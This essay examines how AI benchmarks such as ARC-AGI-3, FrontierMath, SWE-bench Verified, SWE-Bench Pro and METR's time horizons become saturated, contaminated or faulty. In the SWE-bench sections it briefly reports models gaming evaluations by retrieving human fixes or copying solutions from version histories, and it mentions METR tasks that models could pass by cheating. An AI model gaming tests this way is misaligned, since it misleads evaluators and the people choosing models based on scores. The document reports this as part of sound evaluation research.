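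ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the ARC series, consists of small games whose rules the player must work out. People can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on the official harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the test, gives Astra 62.7% on the same harness. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

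| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 1 | Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% |
| | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% |

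The FrontierMath scores come from more than one version of the problem set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that two problems had faults that affected earlier scores, and according to systems-analysis.ru, a second version with 43 Tier 4 problems replaced the first in June 2026. Some of the jump from 38% to 83% could therefore come from the revision. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were tested on the same version, and their scores still differed by almost 15 points.

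On ARC-AGI-3, the standard score rose by 55 points from one OpenAI flagship to the next, which is too sudden for creeping normality to explain. Scores on Tier 4 rose over 14 months and in more steps, but each step was large and public.

Some tests are already saturated when they are published. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the summary of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished physics problems that would typically take a world expert up to a day each. GPT-6 Astra had already solved 98% of them, at under $3 a problem, when the test was published in October 2026. The result is useful evidence of what Astra can do, but nobody can use the test to track further progress.

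### Who noticed

Developers and test-makers announced these losses themselves. OpenAI said at Astra's launch that the model "saturates" both FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated the same month, days after releasing a harder test. The delay in detecting saturation on a test like Tier 4 was days or weeks. ARC Prize wrote that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI at ARC-AGI-3's games, but that Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. SimpleBench is a set of trick questions on which people used to beat every model. Its makers have crossed out the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle on its website.

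A perfect score on an ability test is good publicity for the developer and gives the test-maker a reason to release a new version. There is less reason to question a perfect score on a safety test, because it can look like success.

Researchers had also been criticizing benchmarks for years. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, mainly about benchmarks' shortcomings, and more than half of these were from 2023 or later. All seven reviewers worked at the European Commission's research center, so at least some people inside a regulator knew of the criticism.

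The meaning of "saturated" is less settled than the announcements suggest. OpenAI's table gives Tier 4 scores for five models, from 97.6% for Astra down to 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. If 41 of the 43 problems are private and count towards the score, as systems-analysis.ru indicates, the index from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* is 0.18 for those five models, which is low. Astra had little left to gain on the test, but its score was still well ahead of Opus 5's. Similarly, OpenAI's claim about ARC-AGI-3 rests on a score of 99.9%, which Astra achieved with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. On the standard harness, it scored less than two thirds of the maximum. ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things.

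Saturation can also go unnoticed when an answer key is faulty. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert check of six leading physics benchmarks. All six contained errors, such as wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes, and in many cases the model was right where the key was wrong. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% within four attempts on every benchmark. Much of the apparent room for improvement in the published scores therefore came from errors in the tests. People did miss this loss of validity, but the cause was faulty measurement. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, had similar faults.

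A test sometimes stays in use after people notice that it is saturated. OpenAI still lists the first ARC-AGI, even though the best and worst of its five models differ by only one point on it.

### Was there any validity to lose?

Bean and colleagues based their doubts about benchmarks' original validity on a review in which 29 experts assessed 445 papers chosen from 46,114. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Just 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Most defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, particularly for concepts such as harmlessness.

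They give the example of a benchmark built from AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on every question and still struggle with large numbers, so the score would have been poor evidence of general arithmetic from the beginning.

A test may be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity, and two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately. But for nearly half of these benchmarks, we have no baseline from which to show that validity later declined.

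*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* argues that if a valid test reaches its ceiling, models may have mastered the task. Their scores are still evidence that they can do it, but no longer show which model is best.

FrontierMath is a fair candidate for mastery, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the first version of Tier 4, along with their solutions. If leaked answers had driven the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI kept to itself. Instead, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, though the difference wasn't statistically significant and this was an earlier model than Astra.

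Fresh problems provide better evidence. First Proof (2026) tests AI on new research problems in mathematics, and expert reviewers grade the answers. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and a system built on Astra solved nine. Models of this class can solve very hard problems they haven't seen before.

Language models are much less reliable on problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 significant open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000.

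The 3% understates Astra's ability to solve these problems, because a solution counts only if the model also writes it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. An 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean. Still, near-perfect results on Tier 4 don't show that a model can solve most important open problems.

### What an average of 97% can hide

A high average score can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, so by the usual measure the test was nearly saturated when it came out.

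The researchers then required a model to be right on every try and every variant in a group. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%, so they made at least one mistake in about one group out of seven. Small error rates add up, and a model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right has only an 89% chance of getting four independent answers right. A business that uses the model to process invoices unsupervised would care more about the second figure.

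The stricter consistency score also brought back differences between models. Twelve models scored at least 98.5% when one success in four tries was enough for each question group, but the same twelve ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% on consistency. A benchmark that seems saturated under one scoring rule can therefore still distinguish between models under another, if someone has kept the individual answers.

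In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues chose only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once. This left out the many easy questions that models never miss, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so models probably do better on text-based tasks than the averages suggest.

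### A test as capital that wears out

If test-makers notice saturation so quickly, we still need to explain why saturated tests stay in use. Esposito and Zhang offer an economic explanation. They treat a benchmark's validity, which they define narrowly as precision, as capital that depreciates like a machine and needs continual investment.

In their model, a benchmark's validity is the weighted sum of what its questions contribute. Each question contributes

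*φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*),

where *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *φ* is a function that peaks when the two are equal. Exposure, *z*, runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that has become entirely predictable. A question at exactly the right difficulty with an exposure of 0.3 keeps 70% of its power. The test depreciates as *c* rises past its questions and as *z* grows.

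To restore the test, its owner has to buy questions near the new frontier. Esposito and Zhang assume that each step in difficulty costs more than the last, because fewer people can write such questions and verify the answers. They also assume that test-makers receive only part of the benefit. Suppose $100,000 of new questions would save everyone who relies on a test $300,000 in bad decisions. The investment is worthwhile for society, but a test-maker who collects only a fifth of the benefit would spend $100,000 to earn $60,000. The test-maker would therefore keep the old test, even if everybody knew it was out of date.

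This explains the continued use of stale benchmarks better than forgetfulness does, but its conclusions depend on assumptions that some recent tests don't fit. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 existing problems for FrontierMath Erdős, so nobody had to invent hard problems and their solutions. Other people had already translated 50 of the 68 into Lean. Much of the cost moved from writing the test to running it, with a budget of up to $300 a problem, or $20,400 per AI model. First Proof needed 30 expert reviewers to meet for two days to grade its third batch. *Humanity's First Exam* is harder to reconcile with the explanation, which predicts that easy questions stop separating the best systems, because easy questions still separate them on consistency, though not on single answers.

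### When to retire or refresh a test

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* recommends that test-makers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. The cases above suggest that such a rule should consider both parts of the study's definition, the top score and the spread between leaders. Test-makers who looked only at the top score would have kept LiveBench at 79%, although nobody could tell its leaders apart. They would also have kept FrontierMath Tier 4 if they had looked only at the spread, although Astra had almost nothing left to solve.

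The study also recommends larger tests and published margins of error. Tier 4 has only 41 scored problems, so two models scoring near 90% have to differ by about 13 points for the gap to be statistically significant, if we treat their results as independent. About 1,100 questions would be enough to separate scores of 95% and 93%.

Testing a model on new questions can show how much its old score depended on earlier exposure to the test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have already been exposed to the software flaws in it. The company built a version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so exposure may not explain the whole drop. First Proof avoids the problem by using newly written questions in every batch, and the next batch is due in January 2027.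 Epoch AI expects solutions to its Erdős problems to enter training data eventually. It plans to exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

Replacing a test breaks the trend in scores, much as new norms do for IQ. The best model at launch scored about 5% on Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, so someone who looked only at these scores would think AI had made no progress in mathematics in the 14 months between the launches. Four models have taken both tests, but three solved nothing on the new one, so comparing their scores does little to link the two scales.

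## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test withdrawn by its sponsor

As with the physics benchmarks, errors in SWE-bench Verified made it look as if models had more room to improve than they did. OpenAI released the test in August 2024, and for about eighteen months it was the standard measure of coding skill in AI companies' announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI told other developers to stop reporting scores on it.

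### A bug report and hidden tests

Each task comes from an open-source Python project. Somebody reported a problem, a programmer fixed it, and the project accepted the fix along with tests for it. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the project's other tests still do.

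The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark to track whether models could act autonomously, one of the risks in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Rejecting correct fixes would have made models look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the software library scikit-learn. The bug report described a setting that the library ignored. To pass, a model had to make the library display a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

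OpenAI and 93 software developers therefore checked 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid fixes and 38.3% for vague descriptions; some had both faults. OpenAI chose the final 500 from the remaining tasks. Its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

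The developers mainly looked for tests that were too strict. They could mention lenient ones in a comment but had no separate rating for them. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI can do, had software maintainers review five models' fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests (METR, 2026). The maintainers would have rejected many of them. A pass was therefore never good evidence that a project could use the fix without changes.

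### Warnings from the first day

OpenAI gave the first warning in its launch announcement, writing that models trained on internet text "are likely to be contaminated on the tasks", because the reports and fixes were all public.

Outside researchers began to measure this in June 2025. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only the text of a bug report and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. The models were right on up to 76% of Verified tasks, but on at most 53% of tasks from seven other popular projects. They also did worse on recent reports from the same projects that Verified used. These gaps are hard to explain if the models only knew where things are in famous projects and hadn't seen the Verified bug reports.

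That same month, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, rated the contamination risk as high. They also examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which they considered relatively low. They disagreed with researchers who complained that some bug reports leaked the solution by suggesting a fix, since real ones often do. But they cited work by Wang and colleagues showing that some models' fixes passed the benchmark's tests but broke something else in the software.

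Sometimes the test environment contained the answer. A project's version history records every change, and the copies that models worked on could include changes made after the bug report, including the human fix. The benchmark's maintainers patched this in 2025, after some recent models had looked up the answer in a small fraction of runs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research group also deletes all later history in its own runs.

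In December, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) reported that models were six times better at finding the edited files on Verified than on comparison tasks. Liang and colleagues had found a much smaller gap with different comparison tasks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

| Date | Score on Verified | Warning or decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, 33.2% | OpenAI warns of contamination at launch |
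| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62.3%, or 70.2% with custom software around it | |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 Opus, over 70% | |
| June 2025 | | Liang and colleagues find signs of memorization; Brand and Denain estimate 5–10% faulty tasks |
| About August 2025 | Best score, 74.9% | |
| December 2025 | | A further study finds signs of memorization |
| February 2026 | Best score, 80.9% | OpenAI stops reporting the test |

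### When faults make up most of the failures

By early 2026 the best score had risen only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%) were faulty. In 49, the tests required details of one particular solution. One of these required a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the bug report. In 26, the tests checked for something the description left out, such as fixes to two other bugs. The other seven had various faults.

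OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole test. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited tasks are also faulty.

These faults had been in the test since its release, but their share of the failures grew as models improved, as with the software company's faulty answer key. Suppose that a share *f* of tasks rejects correct fixes and that a model fails all of these. At a score of *s*, they make up

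*f* ÷ (1 − *s*)

of its failures. The table compares the top of Brand and Denain's range, 10% or 50 tasks, with the 82 that OpenAI found.

| Score | Failures out of 500 | Share caused by 50 faulty tasks | Share caused by 82 faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 350 | 14% | 23% |
| 60% | 200 | 25% | 41% |
| 80% | 100 | 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 50 | 100% | Impossible unless the model passes 32 of them |

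With 50 faulty tasks, one in seven of the failures of a model scoring 30% would be on a faulty task. Engineers could still learn from the rest what the model couldn't do. At 90%, they could learn nothing about the model's coding from its failures, and it could improve its score only by passing tasks that a competent programmer should fail. With 82 faulty tasks, a model would reach that point at 83.6%, less than three points above the best score when OpenAI withdrew the test.

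Among these tasks, OpenAI found 31 that it considered almost impossible but that GPT-5.2 had solved. They were worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Contamination therefore supplied details missing from faulty tasks, as well as revealing answers to sound ones.

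### What the models remembered

To measure the extent of the problem, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task for up to 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one description and its fix when given only the task's ID. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 described a fix exactly when given a fragment of the report.

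OpenAI selected these examples and did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered. In September, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) provided an estimate. Experts revealed each bug report piece by piece to models with no access to the code, and checked whether the models mentioned details they hadn't been shown. Each model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled the fix or its tests on more than 18%. The second figure is more convincing, since a good guess can resemble a leaked detail. Neither figure measures how much of a model's score depended on memory, because a model may remember the fix for a bug it could have repaired anyway.

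A lead of a few points would have been doubtful even on a clean test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained almost eight points from custom software that helped it work with the code. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing setup alone can change coding scores by more than the gaps between top models.

### Why it stayed in use

OpenAI withdrew the test on 23 February 2026, just over 18 months after its own first warning and eight months after the outside studies of June 2025. Those intervals measure how long OpenAI took to act on the warnings. The detection lag is harder to measure because the test became less useful gradually. One reasonable dividing line is the score at which faulty tasks cause half of the failures. If 82 tasks are faulty, that score is 67%, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed with its custom software a year before the withdrawal.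 If 50 are faulty, it is 80%, which the best models reached less than six months before the withdrawal.

Meanwhile, companies kept quoting SWE-bench Verified scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic listed them beside their other headline results and the trade press treated them as proof that models were ready for business use. He also cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Some organizations kept using the test after February. Anthropic still reported a Verified score for Claude Opus 4.7, although *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that the company excluded tasks that showed signs of memorization. SWE-bench's website still offers the test for "reliable evaluation". Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" but continues to run it.

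A shifting baseline is a poor explanation for how OpenAI and Anthropic treated contamination, because no one had to remember far back to know about the problem. OpenAI had described the risk in 2024 and reported the scores anyway. Later, both companies added footnotes about memorization to coding scores that they continued to publish.

The faulty tasks are a better candidate for a failure to notice. Three developers had approved each of the 82, and Brand and Denain were looking for faults but estimated far fewer. But they missed errors that had been there from the beginning, which is different from gradually coming to accept them. The errors also became easier to find as models improved, because once models could solve most of the sound tasks, their failures led engineers to the faulty ones. According to OpenAI, the slowdown in scores raised the question of whether tasks were faulty.

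Convenience probably explains much of the remaining delay. A shared score let each company compare its new model with its competitors' models and its own from last year, and a company that dropped the test alone might have seemed to be hiding a bad result. The lack of a replacement explains less, because OpenAI had already been reporting SWE-Bench Pro scores for some months when it withdrew Verified. OpenAI may also have found Verified easier to give up than Anthropic would have, since METR notes that Anthropic's models held the top score for most of the test's history. OpenAI therefore had a commercial as well as a scientific interest in withdrawing the test, though that isn't a reason to dismiss the audit.

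### A replacement that lasted less than five months

SWE-Bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, and its tasks are longer than Verified's. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced that it would track the test on its public dashboard. When OpenAI recommended Pro in February, it said that contamination seemed rarer in Pro and that no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. By April, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI was attaching a note about evidence of memorization to GPT-5.5's score.

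In July OpenAI retracted the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, while human engineers, with five assigned to each task, counted 249.

A score of 80.3% leaves only 144 failures, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of the 200. Overly lenient tests explain at most about 30 of those. On at least 26 others, the model passed despite a test or description that OpenAI considered unfair. It could have guessed a conventional name or remembered the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro in June because models were copying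 solutions from the projects' version histories, much as some had done on Verified.

Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve, and the rankings in its coding index changed. OpenAI's Codex tool running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. A company that bought whichever of these two products ranked higher would have switched suppliers because the test changed.

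Faulty tasks don't always have this effect. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that 25 of the 98 graded tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Milestone had tests that relied on a name or file path that the description didn't state and a programmer couldn't infer. Parts of the software with such a hidden requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed scores but left the overall ranking much the same. In four other benchmarks, Ding found this fault in a third or more of the tasks if the descriptions came from release notes or AI summaries, but in almost none if people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Screening can also miss many faults, as it did with Verified.

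OpenAI has not named a successor to Pro. It asked for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers, and companies have meanwhile begun to publish scores on private tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one of these, Expert-SWE, but did not describe the tasks or give results for other companies' models. Ganhotra objects that outsiders can't check such numbers. He also points out that OpenAI has not published its task-by-task findings for Verified or Pro, although in 2024 it released all of its reviewers' ratings. With a list of the 82 faulty tasks, researchers could rescore old results on the other 418 and see how much of the rise from 33% to 81% remains.

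## METR's time horizon: a measure that outgrows its own tasks

A score on SWE-bench Verified can't go above 100%, and faulty tasks put the practical limit lower. In March 2025, METR introduced a measure with no fixed maximum. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. The chart of this trend became one of the best known in AI. But to place a model on the chart, METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails, and by May 2026 it had too few of them.

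### From success rates to hours

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Each model then attempts every task six times, and software scores the results.

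METR fits a curve to each model's results, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*a*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *a* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *a* is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, but METR noted in its announcement that such models could reliably complete only tasks of up to a few minutes.

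The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so it is easy to misread as the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The even chance of success at a model's horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

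### Why hours looked like a better unit

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks solved, which depends on which tasks the designer chose. Suppose 40 of the 100 problems on a mathematics test need the same technique. Learning that technique could raise a model's score from 30 to 70, while learning three equally difficult techniques might add five points. The scores may still put models in roughly the right order, but a ten-point gain doesn't always represent the same improvement in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares this to a school test, where someone who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

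Measuring tasks by the hours they take people seems to avoid this problem, because a two-hour task takes a person twice as long as a one-hour task, whoever designed the test. METR can also add harder tasks to the same scale, whereas replacing an ordinary benchmark breaks the trend.

Lewis argues that reporting results in hours only hides the problem. A model's horizon grows roughly exponentially with the share of METR's tasks it solves, doubling with each extra six percentage points, or about 14 tasks in a set of 228. The same results therefore form a steep upward curve when plotted in hours and a much straighter line when plotted as raw scores.

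Taking the hours literally also leads to odd conclusions. Lewis quotes horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all earlier progress in computing combined. Lewis suggests that the horizon may grow exponentially because people need many times longer as tasks get harder.

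Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a more specific distortion in the results of 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with human time. It is therefore much easier for a model to progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

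The time horizon is still a natural unit for estimating how much of a programmer's work a model might take over, but it is poorly suited to judging whether AI progress in general is speeding up.

### From one hour to 27

| Published | Model | Tasks used | Horizon in hours | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original 170 | 0.9 | 0.5–1.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Original 170 | 2.3 | 1.1–4.7 |
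| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Original 170 | 4.8 | 1.8–21 |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, re-estimated | Enlarged 228 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged 228 | About 12 | 5.3–66 |
| November 2026 | Best public model | New, harder tasks | 27 | |

The original tasks came from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a new set of 66 short ones. Only 14 of the 170 would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53. The changes fixed confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that models could pass by cheating, and raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31.

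METR ran 14 models on the enlarged task set, much as IQ test publishers give the same people an old and a new edition. The choice of tasks affected the trend. Estimated time horizons fell by 57% and 35% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though both figures came from mostly the same models. The new figure was within the old one's margin of error. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

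The enlarged set narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but the interval for the next model, Opus 4.6, was so wide that the model could be no better than Opus 4.5 or could do tasks longer than a working week. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that length. METR had already warned in its January report that the latest models failed relatively few of the 228 tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called the set "nearly saturated" on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

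With so few failures on long tasks, results on short ones can distort the estimate. According to Lewis, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its horizon by about 25%, even though the model would have done better. The formula uses a single slope for tasks of all lengths, so perfect results on short tasks make the whole curve steeper, and it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

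On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's replacement tasks followed on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about twice the pace METR announced in 2025, but it isn't evidence of a further acceleration during 2026, because METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was already faster, at 89 days (2.9 months).

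The November figure also shows how a noisy reading can mislead an expert. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the software forecasts were much too conservative. METR's November figure, measured on different tasks, was only three hours above the January median.

METR also added tasks that software can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

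### How long a set of tasks lasts

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, we can estimate how long a set of tasks will remain useful:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(longest reliable horizon ÷ today's horizon)

Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 28 months, so tasks that were reliable up to 16 hours should have lasted from March 2025 until July 2027. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would have lasted about 14 months, until May 2026, when METR posted its notice. The close match is partly luck, because METR enlarged the task set along the way and 16 hours is a round number. But anyone who had planned replacements around the published trend would have expected the tasks to last twice as long as they did.

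The formula also shows that harder tasks would extend the measure's useful life only briefly. Raising the limit from 16 hours to 32 adds one doubling, or 3.6 months. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

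| Length of new tasks | Hours to time 50 tasks twice | Weeks for 20 people working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 3,200 | 4 |
| 64 hours | 6,400 | 8 |
| 128 hours | 12,800 | 16 |

Each row takes twice as much work as the one before and extends the limit by the same 3.6 months. By the third row, twenty people would need about as long to time the tasks as the tasks would add to the test's useful life. These figures also assume that every attempt succeeds, because METR's averages count only successful ones.

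METR has instead relied more on estimates. People had been timed on only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most human times in the new November set were also estimates. Estimates let METR extend the scale at a reasonable price, but they weaken the reason for using it, which was that it rested on how long people actually took. If experts guess 32 hours for tasks that would take 16, a model's horizon at that length will be twice as long as it should be, an error equal to 3.6 months of progress.

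### Which people, and which work?

METR times people who are new to each task, and someone who knows the project would be much faster. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals on tasks taken from METR's code. A task that takes a contractor two hours could take the person who normally does it 12 minutes. METR replies that its horizons describe what a new hire or freelancer could do, and agrees that its times probably overestimate how long a professional would take to do equivalent work in their usual job.

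Other choices affect the horizons in different directions. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that people doing the RE-Bench tasks could use AI, which would have shortened their times. METR also ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that counting them would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

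The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task really took people twice as long, every horizon would double and the rate of growth would stay the same. The rate would be wrong only if the error changed with task length. That could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, whose speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this and asked METR for the data.

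Lewis has a different doubt about the trend. Horizons seem to have started growing faster in 2024, about when models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to HCAST's longer ones. If the HCAST tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like an acceleration. METR defends the overall trend with evidence that an exponential curve fits the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line, and that growth has been similar in other fields, though from different starting points.

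METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained and have clear goals that software can check. METR acknowledges that models did worse on its messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole. METR therefore warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of a professional's work.

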